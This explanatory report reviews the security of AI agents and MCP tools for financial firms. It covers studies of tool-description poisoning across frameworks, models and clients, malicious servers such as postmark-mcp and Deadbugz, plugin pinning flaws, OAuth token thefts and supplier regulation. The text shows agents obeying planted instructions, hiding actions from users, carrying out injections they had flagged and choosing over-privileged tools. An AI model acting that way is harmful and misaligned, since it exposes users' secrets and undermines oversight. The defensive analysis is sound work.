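In July 2026 the researchers ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in 12 set-ups, making 9,720 combinations. Eleven set-ups used a framework, and the twelfth called the models without one, as a baseline. Each agent had an honest server with five tools, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. They also ran a web server that acted as the attacker's and logged anything that reached it.

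Attacks succeeded in 2,113 runs, or 22.9% of those that gave a result. In 255 of these, the secret reached the attacker's server, and in another 487 the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret. The remaining 1,371 counted as successes because the agent sent a call or read a protected file. Not all of these weaker cases were near misses, because in 1,067 of them the agent passed the attacker's address to one of the malicious server's own tools, which the researchers had built to record the call without forwarding anything.

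Eight frameworks had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, compared with 25.3% for the baseline, which used no framework. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the code of all eleven frameworks and found that each one passes descriptions to the model without checking them.

Two frameworks did better, though neither was designed to stop this attack. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, refuses to register two tools with the same name, so the 14 of 45 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name failed before reaching the model. Without the 250 affected runs, its rate is 25.0%, about the same as the other frameworks'.

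AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its component for running tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request the attacker wanted. The model still wrote the malicious call. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore warn against choosing AG2 as a hardened framework, since a developer who connects its tools differently could lose the protection without noticing. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code and does little to validate calls.

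Frameworks with similar average rates can still differ for a particular model. Across the eight ordinary frameworks and the baseline, the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points, so a firm should test the combination of model and framework it intends to use.

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
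| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks much better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer model did worse than its predecessor. Greater capability therefore doesn't reliably make a model more or less resistant, and the developer's training probably matters more. However, the scenarios came from published techniques, and some models may have been trained on similar attacks, so an attacker with a new technique could succeed more than 0.4% of the time.

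In four of the ten runs where an attack on Sonnet 5 succeeded, the model's output identified the prompt injection, but the model carried out the instruction anyway. A warning in an agent's messages therefore does not mean that the agent has stopped.

Shaikh and Montaruli then built a simple scanner that a framework could include. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them only because they mentioned a neighbouring tool. Some of the scenarios it missed put the instruction outside the description, and others used wording that its patterns did not cover. A scanner like this would stop the crudest attacks with little effort, but a firm could not rely on it alone.

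The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the host should review tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, called its library "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft, which makes AutoGen, and deepset, which makes Haystack, both treat a connected server as one the user has chosen to trust, although deepset agreed to explain the risk better in its documentation. That position is reasonable, since a library's developers cannot know whom its users trust, but it means a firm that assumes its framework filters tool descriptions is very likely wrong.

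### Which client applications stopped the attacks

People who don't build their own agents depend on a finished client application. Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven of these applications with four poisoned tools in November 2025 and published the comparison in March 2026 in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. The tools tried to make the agent read sensitive files, keep a secret log of the user's activity, show a misleading link, and download and run a script.

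| Client | Attacks stopped | Partly successful | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Cursor, a code editor, had access to the whole file system by default. It gave no warning and showed users little of what a tool call contained. Cline warned users about suspected injections and showed more of each call's details than the others did. Claude Code and Gemini CLI avoided the misleading link only because they run in a text terminal, where the agent could not create a clickable link.

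Most of the protection came from the model rather than the clients. The file-reading attack failed in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to carry it out. When a user added a server, five of the seven clients did not check the tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partially.

Huang and colleagues' design can't establish their claim that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because the clients didn't all run the same model. Most ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor ran its default selection of models, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. Cursor's poor result could come partly from its models. Shaikh and Montaruli's much larger test, which ran the same models through every framework where possible, suggests that the model matters more.

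The ranking by Huang and colleagues also needs to be read with care. It places Cline with Claude Desktop as the most secure, even though Cline downloaded and ran the script when explicitly told to. Four attacks per client are too few to separate the applications in the middle of the table, and the versions tested are now a year old. The finding about approval screens may stay relevant longer. Claude Desktop's window contained every detail of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values, so stolen data could be out of view when they clicked "Approve".

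### postmark-mcp, September 2025

In the first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use, the attack was in the code. Postmark, an email delivery service, had published the code of an official MCP server on GitHub. Someone else copied it, put it on npm as "postmark-mcp" and later added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. The security company Koi discovered the change in version 1.0.16.

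The agent had no way to detect the theft, because the tool sent the email as asked and reported success. The extra line was in the code, so a scan of the tool's description would also have found nothing wrong.

A long list of past versions is poor evidence that a tool has been around for long. Koi presents the Postmark case as a betrayal by a developer who had earned people's trust over 15 good versions, and warns that a tool may be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the harmful version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the good versions cover two days, and users were trusting Postmark's name more than the developer's record.

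Nobody knows how many people had emails stolen. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, but some were of the earlier, harmless versions, and several may have come from one organisation or from automated systems. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, treated those as 300 organisations and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi, which sells a product that blocks such packages, calls this estimate a guess.

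When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying email. Postmark said that it had no part in the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. Any customer could have learned this by asking the company. Postmark told users to remove the package, search their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

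No fixed version followed, because the package had no honest maintainer to write one. On 26 September, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) recorded it as malicious from version 1.0.16 onward. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), published the same day, advises people to avoid the malicious versions. It lists no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw, so a firm that tracks only CVE numbers would have missed the case.

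### Deadbugz, August 2026

A malicious server can be built to pass a firm's trial before approval. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for the security company Pillar, describes a campaign that used a server called "productivity-suite", with one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. Both worked normally until a client had made three tool calls. The server then returned different tool descriptions, which directed the agent to look for passwords and access keys on the user's computer and to hide this from the user.

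MCP lets a server notify its clients that its tools have changed, which legitimate servers need to do whenever they add or improve a tool. The client should have compared the new description with the one the user approved and asked for approval again if they differed. Invariant Labs had demonstrated the same weakness in April 2025, with a harmless-looking tool that later changed its description to misuse a WhatsApp integration.

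Fixing the version can protect a firm against changes in a package it has installed, but not here, because most of the campaign pointed to a remote server, which its operator can change at any time. The harmful text had been in the server's public source code from the start, so someone could have found it by reading the code, though not by running a brief test.

The server's operator tried to spread it through pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests to unrelated projects in 74 minutes. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's settings, four pointed to a hidden file on the user's own machine, and two were entries for directories.

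The campaign seems to have achieved very little. When Pillar reviewed the pull requests, 19 were closed, four were still open, and maintainers had merged none through GitHub's usual mechanism. Fogel reports no confirmed victims. Pillar sells security products and had a reason to publicise the campaign, but others can check its counts against public records.

There was again nothing to patch in the server itself. Pillar told firms to block the server's address, reject the settings changes, and examine the logs of any machine that had connected, especially after a third tool call. It advised client makers to record a fingerprint of each tool's definition at approval, show users any later change, and require new approval before the changed tool can influence a sensitive action. In July 2026, none of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compared descriptions this way, but they request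 the tool list at most once per session, so an agent built on one of them might not receive altered descriptions until a later session.

### Plugin4Shell, September 2026

The usual advice to firms worried about later changes is version pinning, which fixes an integration to one reviewed version. Plugin catalogues for coding agents do this with a 40-character code that identifies a single state of the plugin's files. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four leading coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the approved version but never checked that the code they received was that version.

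Someone who controlled a plugin's source repository could therefore supply different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. That person might be the original author, someone who had stolen the author's password, or a new owner of the repository. The replaced plugin would run with the same access as the employee using the agent. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the swap could happen without the user doing anything.

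Careful review by the catalogue could not have prevented this, because the agent downloads the code to the user's machine after that review. AIR notes that a catalogue could block one form of the attack by accepting only certain code-hosting sites, but this would exclude sites that the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI users.

The "millions of agents" that AIR says are at risk are agents with the flaw, not agents that anyone attacked, and Trent's account mentions only demonstrations that AIR's own researchers built. AIR also sells a plugin catalogue and a filter, which it says the flaw did not affect. OpenAI's public changelog for Codex supports AIR's claim that the flaw existed, since it lists a change that verifies the version of a downloaded plugin.

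AIR told all four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September and found this:

| Agent | Status on 27 September 2026 | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | Change listed publicly |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No relevant change found |
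| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it | Google has moved consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI |

Digital Matters found no CVE number and no advisory from any of the four companies. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 cover dropped connections, scrolling and loading speed, so a firm that decides when to update by reading release notes would have had no reason to hurry. GitHub's documentation described a pinned Copilot plugin as safe from later changes to its repository.

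Claude Code and Codex users can close the gap by updating. For all four agents, Digital Matters recommends controlling who may add new plugin sources and tracking which repositories the pins refer to. That advice matters most to Copilot users, who had no fix to install in late September, and to anyone still running Gemini CLI.

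## Access tokens and permissions held by connected tools

The bank can lose data through a tool even if the tool is well written, free of malicious code and unchanged since the bank approved it. The tool's supplier holds a credential for the bank's account, and anyone who steals it can access the account without going through the agent or the model.

### How delegated access works

OAuth, the standard behind most of these connections, lets a user give one service access to another without handing over a password. Suppose a clerk connects the mailbox tool to the accounts department's email:

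1. The tool sends the clerk's browser to the email provider's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The clerk signs in there and sees a consent screen listing the access the tool wants.
2. If the clerk agrees, the authorisation server issues an access token. Its scope sets what the holder may do, such as read messages but not send them, and its lifetime sets when it expires. The supplier may also get a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the clerk again.
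3. The supplier stores the tokens on its own systems, so that the tool still works when the clerk is away.
4. Each time the agent calls the tool, the supplier sends the email provider a request along with the access token. The provider checks the token and returns the messages.

The clerk's password and any code on her phone protect only the initial sign-in. After that, the provider normally accepts the token from anyone who presents it, which is why engineers call it a "bearer" token.

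Remote MCP servers often involve two tokens. The agent's client uses one to reach the server, and the server uses the other to reach the service behind it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers tested. A server for the note-taking service Notion, for example, holds a Notion token for each user.

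If a supplier stores access tokens for a thousand customers, an intruder who reaches the store can enter all of their accounts. The customers may have done nothing wrong, and the intruder may never encounter their own defences. They may also not notice the intrusion, because requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service that receives them, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) points out.

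### The confused deputy

An attacker can sometimes misuse a tool's access without stealing its token, by tricking the program that holds it. A program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf is called a "confused deputy". For example, an invoice agent becomes one if a planted instruction makes it send a stranger a contract that the stranger has no permission to open.

MCP servers can be confused deputies even when no model is involved. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes servers that connect to an outside service under one fixed identity for all clients. If the outside service has recorded a user's approval of this identity, it may skip the consent screen the next time. A hostile client can then benefit from consent that the user gave to a different client. The guidance requires such servers to record which clients each user has approved and to show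 their own consent page. The page must name the client, the access requested and the address that will receive the result.

Other servers log in once and then serve every caller. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, examined 6,137 MCP servers and found that 2,846 (46.4%) had no authorisation check or reused an earlier approval without checking who was calling. Outsiders could probably exploit far fewer of these, since a local server may be reachable only by its owner. In a separate check of 87 popular open-source MCP projects, the researchers found eight with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

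### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, made by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of them had linked it to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers and sales. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to other applications.

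From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, lists support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities among the records the thieves queried. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data company Snowflake. A customer that had pasted a password into a support case could therefore face a second break-in on another service.

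Larsen said Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's own platform.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers who relied on the notice had little reason to search their logs before Google published its report on 26 August.

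Salesloft first indicated that the theft affected only customers who used the Salesforce connection, but the thieves had also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August Google therefore advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

### Klue, June 2026

Klue sells market intelligence to sales teams, and its Battlecards app connects to customers' Salesforce accounts. An intruder got into the systems that run Klue's integrations, stole customers' OAuth tokens and used them to pose as Klue inside those accounts. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, names seven affected companies, including five that sell security products or services: Huntress, ReliaQuest, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium. Klue says it detected the intrusion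 on 12 June, but Poireault reports that ReliaQuest noticed it first and alerted Klue.

Millward (2026) reports in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that thieves took business contacts, price quotes, tasks and other sales data from Huntress. Huntress found no sign that they had taken passwords or payment details. John Snyder, whose company uses Huntress, considered the data fairly low-level. But Jamf warned its customers that criminals might use the stolen records to impersonate its staff. An extortion group called Icarus claimed responsibility for the theft and gave Klue's customers until 22 June to respond before it would release their data.

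The intruder got in using a credential that Klue had created for a prototype integration. Klue later abandoned the prototype but left the credential active, according to Huntress. Even security firms, which presumably know how to question a supplier, had no practical way to find a forgotten credential inside Klue's systems.

### OpenCode Console, October 2026

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. Console, its optional hosted service, stores a team's API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and uses them to call the models, so team members never see the keys. The supplier stores these keys in much the same way as OAuth tokens, and they carry the same risk, since a copied key works until the AI provider revokes it.

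An intruder reached an old OpenCode system on the night of 16 October 2026. The next morning OpenCode emailed 1.4% of Console's users to warn them that their keys might have been exposed, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). OpenCode has not said how many people that is, and the number can't be worked out from the company's claim of about 13 million monthly users, because that figure covers the whole agent and not only Console.

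As of 19 October, OpenCode had not confirmed that anyone had copied or used a key. Several users reported charges they did not recognise, from about €200 to $1,700. OpenCode linked the breach to a "distillation attack" but did not explain how the two were connected. In such an attack, someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model.

Users who deleted their keys from Console were still exposed, because deleting a key there does not revoke it at the provider. A spending limit set in Console did not help either, because Console tracks only the requests that pass through it.

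As in the Klue case, the weak point was something the supplier no longer needed. Poireault (2026) reports in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that OpenCode told users it had been decommissioning the system.

Intruders stole credentials from Salesloft and Klue, and may have done the same at OpenCode. None of the three cases was a prompt injection. Drift was an AI agent, but even a model that resisted every injection would have made no difference. A buyer who compares only the injection scores that AI companies publish will learn nothing about this risk.

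### JPMorgan Chase's letter to its suppliers

Four months before the Drift thefts, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer warned about this kind of connection in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). The letter objected that online software services now connect directly to a firm's internal systems. Banks used to separate outside connections from their core systems with several layers of checks. Opet argued that with OAuth, a single token replaces all of those layers.

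Opet's example was an AI service that optimises calendars and connects to corporate email with a token and a "read only" role. The service may well save people time, but an attacker who compromises it can read the firm's confidential messages. The read-only scope prevents the attacker from changing anything, but it does not prevent data theft.

In the letter, Opet also complained of poorly protected tokens, suppliers that gain privileged access without clear consent, and hidden dependencies on the suppliers' own suppliers. He wrote that JPMorgan Chase had needed to cut off certain compromised providers over the previous three years, and he asked firms to reject these integration models until better ones were available.

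GARP (2025) reported that the letter caused a stir at that spring's RSA Conference, a large security event, and well beyond it. SC Media's commentary *Why JP Morgan Chase’s Patrick Opet’s letter at RSAC hit a nerve* suggested that Opet had put many security leaders' frustration into words. But an article that CISO2CISO republished reported that analysts couldn't tell what he was asking suppliers to do. Zafin, which sells software to banks, responded with a list of its own controls, including audit trails and role-based access.

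The analysts had a point, because the letter calls for "sophisticated authorization methods" without specifying any. But it does name some existing options. One of them, letting customers host the software themselves, would have helped a good deal in all three cases. If each customer had kept its own tokens, an intruder at the supplier would have found no central store of tokens to steal. Customers would then have to run and update the software, which is much of the work they pay an online service to do. Zafin's audit trails would help a customer find out who had used an account but would not stop a thief with a valid token.

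### What the MCP specification requires

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. The maintainers added OAuth in March 2025 and have tightened the rules several times since, most recently on 28 July 2026. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorisation optional. Remote servers that support it "SHOULD" follow the standard's rules, while local servers should take their credentials from the computer they run on.

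The main rules for those that do follow the standard are these:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Servers accept only tokens issued for them | Required |
| Servers never pass a client's token on to another service | Required |
| Clients and servers store tokens securely | Required |
| Servers with one fixed outside identity get consent for each client that registers automatically | Required |
| Clients use stored credentials only with the authorisation server that issued them | Required |
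| Clients request only the scopes they need | Recommended |
| Authorisation servers issue short-lived access tokens | Recommended |

The required rules mostly stop a token issued for one server from working on another. If an attacker steals a token for the company-lookup server, for instance, the mailbox server must refuse it. Narrow scopes and short lifetimes, which limit what the attacker can do on the company-lookup server itself, are only recommended.

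In practice, the server's author largely decides how narrow the requested scopes are. A client should request the scopes that the server names when it first refuses access. If the server names none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol guidance justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes it needs, and that the user can still decide at the consent screen. But it also lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. A careless author can therefore cause even clients that follow the rules to request every scope.

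Permissions also tend to grow. When an agent attempts an action its token doesn't cover, the server can require additional scopes, and the client should then request them along with all the old ones. Shen and colleagues observe that developers add scopes for new features but never remove them when they retire features. A bank that approved a mailbox tool in January to read email might find by December that the tool can also send and delete email.

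Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, a security vendor's review of the July changes, notes that the standard still does not cover the agent's identity, authorisation of each request, delegation or audit. An official but optional extension fills part of this gap, according to Descope (2025), a login-software company's guide updated for the new version. The extension lets a company's own login system decide which clients may reach which servers on behalf of which employees. The bank's administrators could then make the decision that now falls to the clerk at the consent screen.

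Full compliance with MCP would probably not have prevented the Drift or Klue thefts. The thieves used tokens that Salesforce accepts from its suppliers. These correspond to the second of a remote MCP server's two tokens, the one it uses to access an outside service. MCP requires the server to store that token securely, but the outside service sets the token's permissions and lifetime.

### How much access MCP servers have

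Many servers don't check who is calling. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one let anyone who connected query a company's internal customer database, which held more than 5,000 records of names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

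The same researchers tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. This doesn't mean every OAuth server is flawed, because they tested only servers that let new clients register automatically. They also had to leave out 316 candidates, probably among the better-protected ones, because strict company access controls blocked testing.

Excess permission is harder to measure than missing authentication, because someone has to judge what each tool needs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications for *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*. Of these, 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources, and less popular plugins often contained a disproportionate share of high-risk operations. These counts show what the code can do, but not how many applications have more access than they need, since a lookup tool,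 for example, has to use the network. Shen and colleagues describe a clearer case of excess, a Salesforce tool that can retrieve any record although it needs only sales opportunities.

Agents also use broad access more than they need to. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) defines over-privileged tool selection as choosing a more powerful tool before ruling out a weaker one that would do the job. An agent might do this immediately, or after the weaker tool fails for a temporary reason, such as a dropped connection. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models on 544 such scenarios. Labelling each tool with its level of privilege cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. On most models, though, the label mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried the standard ones.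 A bank that doesn't want the agent to use a powerful tool should therefore disconnect it or withhold the permission.

### Narrower scopes and shorter lifetimes

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its task requires. This limited the harm in the Drift case, for example, where thieves using Drift's email tokens could open only the Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, and no others in the same company.

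A narrower scope could have kept the thieves out of some of the Salesforce records they searched for passwords. The benefit would have varied by customer, since those that used Drift to handle support questions may have needed to give it access to support cases. Klue's customers would have benefited less, because sales contacts and notes are among the main data a sales-intelligence product uses. For an AI provider key, the nearest equivalent to a narrower scope is a spending limit set at the provider, which would have capped the losses that OpenCode's users reported.

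Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen access token. The Drift thieves were active for eleven days, so if access tokens had expired after an hour, they would have needed new ones many times. That would have stopped them only if they had no refresh tokens. Drift evidently held both access and refresh tokens, because Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both. MCP requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for "public" clients, such as desktop programs that can't keep a secret, but a hosted supplier may not be a public client.

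Expiry would have helped most clearly with Klue's own credential. If it had expired when the company dropped the prototype, the intruder could not have used it to get in. At OpenCode, monthly expiry would have helped only a little, because users were reporting strange charges within three days. Once someone has noticed a theft, emergency revocation works faster than expiry.

### Tokens that only one client can use

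A firm can tie a token to the client that received it, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The client holds a secret key and proves with each request that it has the key. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, recommends a related measure, mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. MCP's core rules don't tie tokens to clients. They tie a token to one server but treat it as a bearer token, which any client holding it can use.

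Binding tokens to a key would have stopped the Drift thieves if they had copied the tokens but not the key. A supplier gains little from binding if it keeps both in the same place, so the key needs to be in hardware or a separate system that won't release it. An intruder who can run code on the supplier's machines might still be able to use the key without copying it. That may have been possible at Klue, which reported removing unauthorised code during its clean-up.

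A cruder version is to accept a supplier's token only from the supplier's own internet addresses. Most of the addresses that Larsen and colleagues list for the Drift thieves were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Salesloft presumably had no reason to contact Salesforce through Tor, so an address rule would have blocked those requests.

### A separate identity and a check on each action

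Many agents use the account of the person who set them up. Such an agent has all of that person's access, and its actions appear in the logs as that person's. If the invoice agent had its own account, the bank could give that account fewer permissions than the clerk's and disable it without locking the clerk out.

Drift had a separate identity in its customers' Salesforce accounts, and Google advised customers to search Salesforce's logs for unusual activity by this "Drift connection user". This helped them investigate, but it didn't prevent the theft, because the thieves took over that identity. Similarly, if OpenCode's users had given each tool its own key, as The Hacker News recommends, they could have seen which charges came from Console's key and revoked it without interrupting their other software.

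The most demanding remedy is to authorise each action separately. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs to email a brochure to a customer and search some files for prices. Choosing "Always Allow" for the file search would also permit every later search of any file the tool can reach. The paper's system, Conleash, instead offers options that specify both where an attachment comes from and who receives it. In the bank's case, the clerk could let the agent send documents from the invoice folder to one supplier, and a later attempt to send that supplier a contract would need new approval.

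Checks of this kind are useful against a confused deputy or an injected agent because the host can inspect each call before it runs. They would not have protected the customers of Drift, Klue or OpenCode if only the host had enforced them, because the thieves could bypass the customers' agents and send requests straight to Salesforce or the AI provider. To stop them, the service that holds the data has to check requests itself, for example by refusing a bulk export from an account that normally reads a few records at a time. The bank can set its own agent's rules, but it depends on Salesforce or its email provider to offer such a control.

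## How financial regulators require firms to manage their suppliers

Customers of Drift and Klue lost data through suppliers they had chosen, and their own security could do little once the supplier's security failed. Banks have also relied on suppliers for decades, for rented data centres, card processing and payroll, and financial regulators have written rules on how to choose and supervise them. Most of these rules predate AI agents, but they apply whatever technology the supplier sells.

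Some of the rules are law, which regulators can enforce directly. Others are guidance, which describes practices regulators consider sound. Departing from guidance does not in itself break the law, but examiners, the officials who inspect banks, use it to judge whether a bank is run safely, so banks tend to take it seriously.

### The two principles of the US guidance

In June 2023 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published joint guidance on banks' relationships with third parties. The guidance covers any business arrangement between a bank and another organisation, even one without a contract or payment.

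That breadth matters for agents because many MCP servers are free. If the bank's invoice agent relies on a company-lookup server that a small firm runs at no charge, the guidance probably applies. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a package that a developer downloads from a public catalogue, because the package's author may never have heard of the bank and the two may not count as having a business arrangement.

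The guidance rests on two principles, both of which the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026) quotes with approval. The first is that using a third party "does not diminish or remove" a bank's duty to see that the work is done safely and legally. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster because the lookup service returned a false record, the bank must still answer to its regulator, even if it can recover the money from the lookup firm.

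The other principle is that banks should oversee riskier suppliers more closely. The agencies expect the most thorough oversight when a supplier supports a "critical" activity, such as one whose failure would seriously harm customers or the bank's finances. A low-risk supplier, such as one that provides office plants, needs very little oversight.

This principle is sensible, but agents make the risk harder to rate. A bank that ranked suppliers by how much it pays them would put a free tool last, even if it held an access token for the accounts mailbox. A rating can also go out of date even if the supplier changes nothing, because a lookup service becomes more dangerous once someone connects the contract store and the mailbox to the same agent. The bank therefore needs to rate the combination of tools connected to each agent as well as each supplier.

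### From planning to termination

The guidance follows a supplier relationship through five stages. Applied to the lookup service, they look roughly like this:

| Stage | What the agencies expect | For the company-lookup service |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decide why the bank needs a supplier, what could go wrong and who will oversee it | Staff decide whether the agent needs live lookups and what it may send out |
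| Due diligence | Check the supplier's finances, experience, security and reliance on subcontractors | Staff find out who runs the server and on whose machines |
| Contract | Agree on the service, access to information, audits and how to leave | The bank may find only standard terms on a website |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check performance and look for changes in the risk | Staff watch for new tool descriptions, new owners and outages |
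| Termination | Replace the service, bring it in-house or stop using it, and deal with data and access | Staff disconnect the server and revoke any tokens |

The cases described earlier went wrong at different stages. Ordinary due diligence would have exposed postmark-mcp. Catching the change in Deadbugz's tool descriptions required monitoring. Klue's forgotten credential was a failure at the termination stage, but it happened at the supplier rather than the bank.

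If a supplier refuses to answer questions, the agencies expect the bank to record what it could not find out, understand the resulting risk and consider other ways to reduce it. With a small lookup firm, the bank could give the agent a second source to check addresses against, but it may have few alternatives when the supplier is a large model provider.

The stages also depend on somebody at the bank knowing that a relationship is beginning. An employee who adds a connector to a general-purpose assistant can be using a tool within a couple of minutes of first hearing about it. The guidance doesn't prevent this, so the bank has to prevent it through the assistant's settings, for instance by letting only administrators add connectors.

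### The EU's binding rules

The EU took a more prescriptive approach. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a regulation, so it applies directly as law in every member state. It has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers most kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers, crypto-asset service providers and credit rating agencies. Its supplier rules deal with information and communication technology (ICT).

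Like the US guidance, DORA holds a firm fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it uses an ICT supplier, and lets it take account of its size and risk in deciding how to comply. But DORA requires much of what the US agencies only recommend. Before signing a contract, the firm must assess whether the service supports a "critical or important function" and whether the contract would make it too dependent on one provider. The contract must contain certain clauses, and the firm must have an exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. The firm must also report major incidents to its supervisor within set deadlines.

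The most distinctive duty is the register of information, a record of all the firm's contracts for ICT services. The firm must keep the register up to date, mark in it which contracts support critical or important functions, and make it available to the authorities. Supervisors can combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms share. They used the registers to help choose the critical third parties they now oversee directly. *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings* (Sikder, 2026) puts the number of these third parties at 19.

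DORA defines ICT services to include digital and data services that a provider supplies on an ongoing basis, so a subscription to a remote lookup server would very likely count. If the bank instead downloads an open-source server and runs it itself, there may be no contract to record. A technical standard under DORA partly addresses this by requiring firms to track third-party software libraries, including open-source ones, in services that support critical or important functions.

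Even a perfect register would list only the companies the bank has contracts with. If the lookup firm rewrote a tool's description, the register entry would stay the same. The register is still useful after an incident. When Google advised all Drift customers to treat their tokens as compromised, a firm with a complete list of suppliers could check in minutes whether it used Drift.

### The EBA's guidelines for other suppliers

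DORA doesn't cover suppliers that mainly provide something other than technology, such as a company that handles a bank's paperwork. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU body that writes common standards for bank supervisors, published final guidelines for these suppliers on 18 September 2026. They replace its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing and cover more kinds of firm and arrangement, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

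These EBA guidelines are not law in the way DORA is, but national supervisors must follow them or explain why they don't. Firms are to manage suppliers through much the same stages as in the United States. The guidelines had no effective date yet when Morrison Foerster wrote in October. Firms will have two years to bring existing arrangements for critical or important functions into line.

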